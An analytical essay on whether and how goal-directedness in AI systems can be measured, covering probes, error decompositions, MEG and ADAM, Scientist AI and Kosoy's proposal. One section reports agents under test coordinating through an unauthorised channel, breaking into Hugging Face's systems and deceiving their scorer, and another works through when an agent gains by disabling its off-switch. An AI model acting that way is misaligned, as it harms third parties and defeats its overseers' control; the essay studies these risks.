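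Researchers trained versions of Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. One version learned from its errors on every token (dense training) and another from its error on a single random token in each text (sparse training). The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their activations. When they applied it to models trained on a different set of mathematics problems, it rated those trained on one token as the most sparse, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on every token. Its accuracy on densely trained models was above 70 per cent.

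The classifier detects something that carries over between datasets, but it is doubtful whether that is goal-directedness. All the models were learning to predict text. Training on one token gives a model fewer corrections, but it doesn't reward the model for any later effects of its output. The classifier may have learned to recognise how much correction a model received. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* makes a broader objection, that such methods depend on the classifier generalising from examples somebody has already labelled as goal-directed. Llama-2 is also several generations old.

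### Wrong moves and wrong maps

A system that competently pursues a goal will still make mistakes if it has false beliefs about its surroundings, and an observer who sees only its behaviour may wrongly conclude that it isn't pursuing the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined both the moves and the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model saw a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

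The model made the best possible move every time on open floors, but only 67 per cent of the time in mazes. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as heading right. Changing the grid in these ways is a small version of the test that revealed the CoinRun agent's habit of heading right.

A different change did reveal a bias towards a key that the model didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and only one passed the key, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to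 associate keys with progress from text about games. If so, ordinary text prediction can produce a bias towards an object that has no use in the task.

To find out what the model "believed" about the grid, they trained a *probe*, a small separate network that takes the model's activations and guesses what is in each square. It was right about 70 per cent of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was much less reliable about walls. They then calculated the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with what the model did:

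| Density of walls | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open floor) | 100% | 95% | no wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 95% | 89% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 87% | 80% | 50% |
| 1 (maze) | 67% | 66% | 37% |

On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from poor maps rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

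The evidence for this is weaker than the figure suggests. There are only four possible moves, and in open areas two are often equally good, so some matches must be due to chance. The real grid also predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does, at about 87 per cent compared with 82.5 per cent. We would expect the reverse if the model acted on the decoded map. The match improves when the analysis allows several possible positions for the model and the goal, but that also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

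Changing the activations would be a stronger test. If they hold the model's belief about where the goal is, replacing them with activations from a grid with the goal elsewhere should make the model head there instead. In preliminary experiments, replacing activations in a single layer at the positions where the probe worked had no effect. Only replacing them in all layers at once and at certain other positions changed what the model did. The probe shows that information about the grid is present, but not that the model uses it in the form the probe extracts.

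A second probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves. Using activations from just before the model started reasoning, the probe got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With activations from after the reasoning, this rose to 66.5 per cent. The earlier activations worked better for predicting the first five moves together, although they gave the right sequence only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. This is some evidence that the model plans ahead, at least in outline, on a task where it can see the whole grid.

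### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Goal-directed AI is worrying mainly because its errors could be consistent. A system that steadily pursues the wrong goal will keep pushing events in the same direction, unlike one that fails in a different way each time. Hägele and colleagues measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much varies between attempts.

They divide the error into *bias*, the error of the model's average answer, and *variance*, the scatter of its answers around that average. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is 10, so the error is all from variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1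 for the second.

The tests included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems from real software projects, and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. None of these is close to the current frontier. Three results stand out:

- Errors were more incoherent on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Harder questions take longer, so the experimenters also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.
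- Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind. On easy questions, the errors that remained were more coherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest, they were equally or more incoherent, although this trend was noisy.
- Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. An agent usually can't do this with actions, because it can't return the world to its earlier state and try again.

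In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that their aim improved faster than their reliability in reaching the target. The researchers expect that the failures of future systems on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

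I think this goes further than the data. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall. If bias contributes 6 units of error and variance 4, the share is 40 per cent. If they fall to 1 and 3, it rises to 75 per cent. The risk from a wrong goal depends on how much bias remains and what it leads to, not on bias's share of the error.

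A model can also have a consistent goal and give inconsistent answers. A student who wants to pass an exam but doesn't know an answer may guess differently each time. Conversely, a model that always gives the same wrong answer may just have learned a common misconception. The measure suits the programming problems better because there it scores which tests the code passes, so two very different programs can count as the same outcome.

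Hägele and colleagues also note that their tasks had no serious mismatch between what developers rewarded and what they wanted. When such a mismatch exists, the researchers expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will pursue the wrong target more reliably.

### Judging the motive behind a real attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They judged that the agents'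 main goal was to learn how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

This judgement rests on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' private reasoning, tens of thousands of messages between agents, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, not on a formal measure of goal-directedness. Many agents were correctly confident that their tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They had already found another way to produce correct answers, but believed the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. Stolen answers would therefore have been of little use to them, while information about the scorer might have helped. The attack also grew out of earlier joint projects to deceive the scorer. Activity declined when the attack turned up nothing useful for deceiving it, though many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time.

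This is Dennett's intentional stance, applied with unusually good access to what the agents wrote while deciding. The evidence has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that the attacking agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

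This case would have been difficult to settle with MEG because the question was which goal the agents had, not whether they had one. Learning about the scorer and stealing answers both required access to the same systems, so until the agents had that access, the two goals predicted much the same actions, like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. A version of Kenton's test could separate the two goals. Experimenters would put the agents in an isolated copy of the environment, tell them exactly how the scorer worked, and see whether they still tried to break in. Wijk and colleagues could not have run this test on the model behind most of the attack, because they had no way to query it.

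The agents also influenced each other. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest of the group. With each agent's own score as the target variable, these agents would appear to have little interest in passing the test, although they were part of a large and persistent effort to pass it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that measures like MEG assume a single agent whose utility doesn't depend on what other agents decide, and that the calculations quickly become intractable without that assumption. Even with just two mice competing for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do.

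## Do these accounts capture what it is to have a goal?

The example of two mice competing for cheese comes from *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard. They conclude that any score for goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the model an observer chose for it, so nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, the formal proposals don't capture a property that a system has independently of an observer.

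### Does MEG find goals that aren't there?

Several of their examples are variations on the one that introduced MEG, in which a mouse goes left or right to find cheese:

- The grid contains no cheese. No move is better than any other, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as possible. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that, on this definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.
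- A stone takes the place of the mouse. It can't move, so random and optimal behaviour are again the same.
- A black hole takes the place of the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

MEG is zero for the empty grid and the black hole, because assuming a goal that every policy serves equally well predicts behaviour no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the empty grid scores zero, but object that this is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but a tie at zero only means that none of the behaviours is evidence for the goal. They also suspect that the theorem about outcomes a system can't influence might not apply to the black hole, because the mouse's choice does change its path. The score is still zero, because it depends on expected utilities, which are all equal.

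The stone's score depends on which options the observer lists, and the definition leaves that choice to the observer. The score is zero if the list includes only what the stone can do by itself. But suppose the observer lists left, right and stay, because someone could push the stone either way, and the cheese is on a random side. The stone always stays, so it never gets the cheese. Moving away from the cheese would also miss it, so a policy of always missing the cheese gives staying and moving away a probability of 1/2 each, compared with 1/3 for guessing. The stone then scores ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41 nats, because MEG counts consistent failure in the same way as consistent success.

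The empty grid does show a limitation, but the opposite of the one they describe. A hungry mouse that searches every corner seems to want cheese more than one that wanders aimlessly, yet both score zero. We could tell them apart by putting cheese in the grid half the time. A mouse that always goes to the cheese when it is there then scores 0.35, while one that moves at random still scores zero.

The example with two mice is harder to answer. Each mouse smells the cheese and sees the other's decision, and both decide at once. Each decision then causes the other, and the causal models that MEG uses can't contain a loop. An observer can remove the loop by dividing the episode into moments, so that each mouse reacts to the other's previous move, or by treating one mouse's actual habits as part of the other's surroundings. With the second method, if the second mouse always heads for the cheese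 and mice that arrive together share it, going to the cheese is still the first mouse's only best move, so it scores 0.69 for going there.

This leaves out strategy. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Game theorists have methods for such problems, but Rajcic and Søgaard report that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. That may make MEG impractical for groups, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about what each mouse wants. Rajcic and Søgaard also say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

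### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general argument for observer-relativity. They start from four conditions for agency, and argue that nobody can check any of them without first making a choice:

- An agent has a boundary. Niels Bohr pointed out that when someone explores with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
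- It is the source of its own actions. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not, but whether a formal test agrees depends on which variables the observer includes.
- It has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of keeping it at 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- It adapts. A fixed rule for responding to inputs gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes. We can call that adaptation or not, as with the travel-booking program when its flight was cancelled.

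They call the four choices together a *reference frame* and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to one. Kenton and colleagues had already described their intervention test as relative to "a choice of variables that appear in our causal model".

A measurement can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective, provided we state the frame. A train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 200 km/h relative to the track, and neither is a matter of opinion. Similarly, everyone who uses the same variables and options will calculate the same MEG for the mouse.

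The comparison with physics is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues don't define frames mathematically or prove their main claim, and they leave open how to choose a frame. One principle they suggest is to prefer frames with more predictive or explanatory power, which is close to Dennett's criterion. Using it would make the choice less arbitrary than they say, since some frames lead to much better predictions than others.

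Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures are useful, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. They would rather put systems in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without attributing goals. But to tell whether a system is persisting, an observer has to decide what it is persisting at, and so still has to make some of the same choices.

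### Cheese, this cheese, or an end to hunger

Even after choosing a frame, an observer may not know how finely to describe the goal. The mouse might want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or relief from hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether it would run after a new piece that replaced the old one, and whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese later. We can always add another condition to a goal, such as winning a tennis match in under an hour instead of just winning it, and the behaviour may fit both versions.

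Experiments can separate two goals if they ever call for different actions. Suppose the cheese has always been cheddar, so that wanting cheese and wanting cheddar get the same score. We then put cheddar on one side and brie on the other. Wanting cheese now scores zero, because both sides have cheese and the goal doesn't help predict which way the mouse goes. If the mouse always goes to the cheddar, wanting cheddar scores 0.69. If it goes to each side equally often, both goals score zero, and we need another test with brie on one side and nothing on the other. To test for hunger, we could feed the mouse first.

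Each test answers only one of an unlimited number of questions, so some ambiguity always remains, and the formal measures resolve it differently. MEG tends to favour narrower goals because fewer policies achieve them, as in the CliffWorld experiments. ADAM subtracts the length of a goal from the length of the skill it explains. An extra condition makes the goal longer, but it adds to the skill only if it is hard to meet.

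Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this problem applies to real mice as well as to formal measures, and it also applies to people. Someone who goes to the same café every morning may never have considered whether she wants the coffee or a chance to sit down, but she still has some reason for going. We may never be able to say exactly which goal a system has, but a mouse that goes to cheese still differs from a stone.

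### Identical behaviour from different mechanisms

A behavioural account defines goals by what a system does, or would do, in each situation, while a mechanistic account defines them by the system's internal computation or representations. ADAM, MEG and the comparison between agents and devices are all behavioural.

One argument for defining goal-directedness by behaviour is that researchers want the concept to help them predict how safe and capable an AI system will be, and both depend only on what the system does. If two systems would act identically in every possible situation, they are equally safe and capable, even if one is an enormous lookup table and the other contains a miniature person. Calling one of them more goal-directed therefore wouldn't help with the prediction. Researchers still have to look inside real systems because nobody can observe everything a system would do, but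 what they find is only evidence about its behaviour.

This argument has a gap, because something can matter only for its effects without being defined by them. Whether a bridge is safe depends only on whether it stays up, but engineers define corrosion by the state of the steel. Corrosion is worth knowing about because it causes collapses, and goals may likewise be worth knowing about because they cause behaviour.

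Anger is a closer comparison. Knowing that a man is angry helps us predict whether he will punch someone, but two equally angry people can act differently, for example if one is tired and goes to bed. People can also pretend to be angry, or be angry and only imagine the punch. Defining anger in terms of punches would miss most of this.

A defender of the behavioural definition can reply that if a man would act exactly like an angry person in every situation, we don't need to know whether he is really angry to predict his punches. This is correct, but "every situation" is a very strong condition. A lookup table covering every possible 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need about 10^470 entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Any two physically possible systems that behaved identically over such a range would probably have to compute in similar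 ways.

In practice, we know only that two systems have behaved alike in the situations someone has tried. Their mechanisms matter because they determine what the systems do in other situations. We can predict that the two tic-tac-toe players will behave differently when the rules change because we know how each one works. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about their own measure. They think reverse-engineering a network's algorithm might reveal which variables it is directed towards, in a way that still holds in new circumstances. But they consider the methods for this immature, and so find behavioural measures more practical for now.

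The argument from prediction also leaves out another reason to ask about goals. To build a machine that does what people want, we need an account of what they want, and it is less clear that behaviour alone should define that.

Mechanistic accounts have difficulties too, because systems can pursue the same goal by very different computations, so a detector that works on one may fail on another. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained classifiers to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

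This conclusion seems too strong, because the weights determine everything a network does. Running each network on a few examples from both tasks would presumably show which task it had learned, unless its rule happened to work for both. The experiment mainly shows that these classifiers couldn't identify the task from the weights.

Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a 2024 study of mice that is more relevant to how animals pursue goals. It found that the animals' brains tracked progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If so, researchers who looked only for a representation of the goal might find nothing, even in a system that reliably reaches it.

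### Wanting something and being good at getting it

A weak chess player may want to win just as much as a grandmaster. Dennett's approach can allow for this by attributing worse beliefs to the weak player rather than a weaker desire. Several of the formal measures instead give the weak player a lower score.

With ADAM, this follows from the skill term, which is the length of the shortest program that does as well as the system. Any program that matches the grandmaster also does at least as well as the weak player, so the weak player's skill term can't be larger than the grandmaster's. So if two systems have the same goal and beliefs, the one with the higher score must be better at achieving the goal.

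MEG falls quickly as performance gets worse. A mouse that finds the cheese 60 per cent of the time scores only 0.02, compared with 0.69 for one that always finds it. But the first mouse might want cheese just as much and find it less often because a cold has weakened its sense of smell.

We can partly correct for this by adding what the mouse perceives as a variable. Suppose its sense of smell points the right way 60 per cent of the time. Always following the smell is then the best available policy, so a mouse that does this scores the full 0.69 despite its wrong turns. Arghal and colleagues made a similar correction when they compared a language model's moves with the map they had decoded from its activations. Everitt and colleagues similarly used an effort score that compares a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow.

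These corrections require the observer to know what the system perceives or can do. They also don't help when a system has no relevant ability. Someone who longs to write an opera but has no idea how to start may do nothing that reveals the goal, in which case a behavioural measure would not detect it.

Performance should still count, though. If a traveller says she wants to be in Lisbon by Thursday and has a ticket, but spends the day of departure watching television, we would doubt that she had that goal, because she was able to go. Having a goal seems to require only a little ability, but also consistent use of the ability one has. ADAM and MEG combine ability and consistency in one number, so a low score could mean that either is missing.

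### Goals that don't fit a utility function

All these measures represent a goal as a utility function, and assume that a system with the goal tries to achieve high expected utility. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes what this leaves out, drawing on a proof that a reward function can represent a set of preferences only if they satisfy five axioms, four of which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. One axiom requires the agent to be able to compare any two outcomes, but a person might have no common scale for a walk on the beach and breakfast, or for happiness and justice. Another axiom rules out caring about risk for its own sake.

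The economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known example of such people, who face two choices:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | €1 million for certain | 89% chance of €1 million, 10% chance of €5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of €1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of €5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take the safer option in choice 1 and the riskier one in choice 2. No utility function for money allows both. If u(1), u(5) and u(0) are the utilities of one million, five million and nothing, the safer option's advantage in both choices is

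0.11 · u(1) − 0.10 · u(5) − 0.01 · u(0)

so someone who prefers the safer option in one choice should prefer it in the other.

Suppose a woman faces the two choices equally often and always answers in this way. If a utility function for money makes her answer to choice 1 more likely, it makes her answer to choice 2 less likely to the same degree. The best prediction therefore gives each option a probability of one half, and her MEG for money is zero. The measure gives no sign of a goal, even though her behaviour is perfectly predictable and easy to understand, since missing out on a certain million would be especially painful.

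We can fix this by letting utility depend on which choice she faced as well as on the money, which raises her score to the maximum of 0.69. But the more things we let a utility function depend on, the closer it comes to a contrived one that rewards a system for whatever it does.

Conflicting aims cause a similar problem. Suppose a smoker throws away his cigarettes every morning and buys more every evening. No single ranking of having cigarettes and not having them fits both actions.

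Kosoy replies that utility can be a useful model without being exact. ADAM, for example, only measures how well a system does on a goal and doesn't require it to maximise anything. A traveller who wavers between saving time and saving money may still do much better on some simple combination of the two than any short program could, and that combination then explains most of her skill.

This defence works well if a system is consistent apart from occasional lapses. It works less well for the smoker, whose inconsistency is the main thing to explain. If we average his morning and evening preferences, we get a man who is indifferent to cigarettes, which is wrong at both times of day. Modelling him as two agents who take turns would be more accurate, but none of these measures includes such models.

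### Learning and feedback as conditions for agency

Philosophers and biologists have proposed conditions for agency that behavioural scores don't measure. Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that an agent must control its actions through a mechanism of its own, which it can acquire only by learning. On this view, a newborn isn't yet an agent, but becomes one by acting on the world and noticing how the world responds.

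Räz uses the example of a simple learning program that defends a line against an attacker, who shows an arrow before each move. The program can block an attack by moving the same way as the attacker, but first it has to learn from experience what the arrows mean. As it learns, its designers gradually hand over control to it.

Suppose a programmer types the trained defender's final settings into a second program, and neither program learns anything further. Both will make the same moves with the same probabilities, so any purely behavioural measure will give them the same score. But only the first program has learned anything, so by Räz's condition only the first could be an agent. The condition seems reasonable for deciding who is responsible for the moves, since the programmer chose the second program's settings. It is less convincing as a condition for having a goal. Many spiders build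 a working web at their first attempt, and building a web seems at least as goal-directed as looking for cheese.

Feedback is a more common condition. Tomasello (2025), in *Agency and Intentionality*, starts from the fact that evolution can't prepare an organism for every situation it might meet. Some organisms are instead feedback control systems, which pursue goals, decide how best to do so in the current situation and monitor whether their actions are working. His *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025) describes a series of increasingly complex designs of this kind along the evolutionary line to humans.

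*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI systems, defines software agents in a similar way. An agent perceives, keeps track of its state, decides, acts and adjusts to the results, in a closed loop. This definition excludes a single call to a language model and a script that does the same thing whatever it observes.

Language models have come much closer to meeting this condition in recent years. *Predictive Minds* (2023) described their loop between action and perception as open, or at least very slow, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year and the effects of a model's outputs mostly didn't feed back into that training. It predicted that developers would close the loop for commercial reasons. They have since partly done so, through reinforcement learning and by running models in a loop with tools.

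A thermostat has a closed loop, so a closed loop isn't enough for having a goal in any interesting sense. Tomasello's stricter condition requires a system to monitor whether its actions work, and the thermostat with the rewired heater doesn't do that.

Feedback also isn't necessary for every goal. A woman who writes a will is trying to bring about an outcome she will never observe. She can do this because she has learned about families and courts from situations where she did see the results. A system may therefore need feedback to become capable of having such goals, even if it can then pursue a particular one without feedback.

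## What would a reliable separation buy for safety?

If researchers settled these disputes and could reliably tell which AI systems have goals, the benefit for safety would depend on how much of the danger comes from goals.

### Which goals are dangerous?

The main argument that goals are dangerous relies on *instrumental convergence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. These include staying in operation, gaining resources and becoming more capable. An AI trying to prove theorems and one trying to cure a disease would both benefit from more computers, and neither can make progress after someone switches it off. Either might therefore resist its operators without any hostility towards them, while a forecaster that isn't trying to bring anything about lacks this reason to resist.

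The argument doesn't cover every system with a goal. The AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that it applies only to agents whose final goals are large enough to benefit from power, and which recognise this and act on it even when it leads to extreme outcomes. He calls this combination goal-directed agency and breaks it down into six traits, each a matter of degree:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
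- Planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it judges plans by their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: the whole system works towards the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

The travel-booking program has some ability to plan and adapt but almost no scale. A question-answering system could lack planning or consequentialism altogether. The formal tests are a poor guide to scale, since a system with only short-term aims may still have a high MEG score.

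The length of time an agent's goal covers matters because power takes time to gain and use. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for each day it works, and its operators have a 1 per cent chance of switching it off on any day. It could spend three days disabling the switch instead of working. If its goal covers only the next week, it expects 6.7 points if it leaves the switch alone and 3.9 if it disables it. If the goal covers a year, it expects 96 points with the switch left alone and 351 with it disabled. Disabling the switch becomes worthwhile when the goal covers about four weeks. The agent also has to be able to disable the switch, and to know that it can.

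The content of the goal also matters. A very capable agent with the goal of remaining under human control might never seek power. But a modest goal can become dangerous if a system pursues it without limit. If the booking program tried to make the traveller's arrival in Lisbon as certain as possible, controlling the airline's computers would always help a little.

Developers can't rely on short training tasks to keep an AI's goals small. Ngo notes that humans evolved in a fairly limited environment, yet some now try to influence the whole world for centuries. A test for goals would also miss the danger from an AI that gains power without seeking it, as one could by trading shares very successfully without understanding the effects on society.

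### Raising the alarm during training

Developers could use a measure of goal-directedness to check whether training has produced a goal that nobody intended. Suppose one training run in 100 produces a system with a dangerous goal, and a test flags 90 per cent of those systems and 5 per cent of the others. In 10,000 runs, the test would flag 90 dangerous systems and 495 harmless ones, and miss the other 10 dangerous ones.

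After a false alarm, the developers have to investigate and perhaps do another training run. A miss could be far worse. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the developers should hold back any system with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerous. A flagged system has a 15 per cent chance, so they should clearly hold it back. But a system that passes this fairly good test still has about a 0.1 per cent chance, so passing would barely justify releasing it.

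More than five out of six alarms are false, so a company in a hurry may start to ignore them. It may also adjust each flagged system until the alarm stops, which could remove whatever the test detects and leave the goal in place. Repeating the test helps only if its misses are random. For example, an observer who never measures temperature will keep missing the goal of a mouse that runs to the warmer side.

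A useful alarm would also have to identify a system's goal, because a test that only detected whether a system had one would flag the booking program every time. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed to know which goal the agents were pursuing. They were also studying a group, and Ngo thinks a group of AIs can be strongly goal-directed even if none of its members is.

### Building a system without goals

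Developers would have less need for such an alarm if they could build very capable systems that never acquired goals. Ngo thinks this may be possible because he sees agency as a set of abilities that training has to select for, rather than a product of intelligence alone. But he adds that the tasks most likely to produce general intelligence, such as surviving in a complex environment, may also select for agency.

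In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a design for such a system, called Scientist AI. They trace unintended goals to two ordinary parts of training. A model trained to imitate human writing may also learn human drives, such as self-preservation. And if developers reward a model for answers people like, it may learn to choose answers for their effects on people.

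To avoid the first problem, Scientist AI separates claims from facts. If a website says that a drug is safe, the training data record only that the website said so. "The drug is safe" is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability as part of explaining why people said what they did. Users can then ask whether the drug is safe rather than what someone would write about it. The system also treats a text in which somebody begs to stay alive as evidence about that person rather than as a pattern to continue.

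To avoid the second problem, developers fix the data before training and score the predictor only on how well it explains that data. They must not reward it for anything that happens after its release. They also can't choose between two versions by comparing their accuracy in use, because that could favour a version whose forecasts made events easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariant* training.

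Their formal definition requires a predictor to treat possible futures alike if nothing in the past distinguishes them. In their example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor that treats up and down alike can't steer the number to 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally towards −5. It could still steer the number to zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero where it is. The condition therefore rules out many hidden goals, but not all.

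Whenever the system needs to act, a separate program with readable code calls the predictor. Before releasing an answer, the program uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. For example, raising the risk from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent adds 1.1 to the log-odds. Small increases can add up, since a hundred answers that each added 0.05 to the log-odds would raise a risk of 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent. Developers therefore have to check the whole deployment as well as each answer.

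Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. In July, LawZero, the Montreal non-profit where he directs the research, published a formal safety case. It describes a design rather than a finished system. It lists requirements for separating claims from facts but gives no complete algorithm for doing so, and it leaves its main assumptions about language to be tested in later experiments.

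### Guarantees for predictors

If we knew that a system was a predictor, we would also know which theorems might apply to it, such as Solomonoff's bound on prediction error, which has no general counterpart for agents. Even with such a bound, the system could still do harm by giving accurate answers.

Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a different kind of theorem, about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount, even with the safeguard that withholds answers. The theorem is

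P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

Suppose we group the predictors that random initialisation can produce by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

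The proof takes only a few lines. The hard part is showing that R and C are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, and that R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users seriously, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

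This number is meant only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But a goal would make errors occur together. A single rule, "approve everything said to these users", would produce all 10,000 errors. If the rule takes 100 bits to state, and random networks favour short rules as the Solomonoff prior does, about 10^(−30) of them would follow it. That is still a tiny share, but nobody knows whether networks favour short rules this way, and some harmful rules might be shorter. The design's requirement that training include questions about harm may be better protection, because a predictor with such a rule would score badly on them.

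Researchers could try to refute the claim about R by looking for dangerous predictors within groups that have similar scores. Finding many would show that R is large, but finding none wouldn't show that it is small. The theorem also measures danger by what the training data imply, so a predictor can count as safe and still cause harm if the data don't reveal the hazard.

### Finding the person an AI should serve

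Kosoy wants to use a formal account of agency to build an AI that does have goals, namely those of a particular person. The AI would work out what the person values and pursue it more effectively than the person could. To do this, it first has to pick out that person from everything else in the world. Her proposal, originally called PreDCA and now called *Computational Superimitation*, works roughly as follows:

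1. The AI considers hypotheses about the universe and works out which programs each hypothetical universe is running. The theory treats an agent, including a person, as a kind of program.
2. It uses ADAM to decide which of these programs are agents.
3. It identifies its user among the agents by looking at what causes what.
4. It infers the user's goals from the user's program as it was before the AI had any influence, so that it has no reason to change the user.
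5. It pursues those goals.

In the original version of step 3, the AI looked for its *precursors*, meaning agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It discarded any hypothesis implying that some precursor was clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. This was meant to stop it from serving imaginary beings who might be running the world as a simulation. In a later version, the AI starts in a room with the user, who reads its output on a screen while it watches through a camera. The AI and the user then affect each other more quickly and directly than the AI and any other agent do.

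A false alarm from the agent detector would be serious here. Kosoy warns that if the room contains another agent or the ADAM threshold is wrong, the result could resemble the film *The Fly*, in which a scientist's machine merges him with an insect that got in unnoticed.

Treating the user as a program helps because the program determines what the user would do in every situation, which nobody could learn by watching. But ADAM may reveal an agent's exact goal only when the agent's score is infinite, and the AI couldn't improve on such an agent. For a real person, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater ability. Kosoy hopes that faster computation will give the AI enough of an advantage to outweigh those errors.

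All of this is still informal. It depends on a version of ADAM that accounts for computing time, and Kosoy leaves it to others to work out how to extend it from one user to a group. She is fairly optimistic that her agenda leads to a solution but less sure that it will do so in time. In her interview with Petillo, she expected AI that threatens human survival to be several decades away, later than many people who worry about it expect.

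### Competition from agents

Even a perfectly safe tool may not help if people prefer agents. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they will, partly because having a person approve every action slows a system down. If a human supervisor accounts for half of a trading system's decision time, no improvement to the software can more than double the system's speed. People may also eventually make the results worse. When people and chess programs played as teams, the people at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, were increasingly deciding the games.

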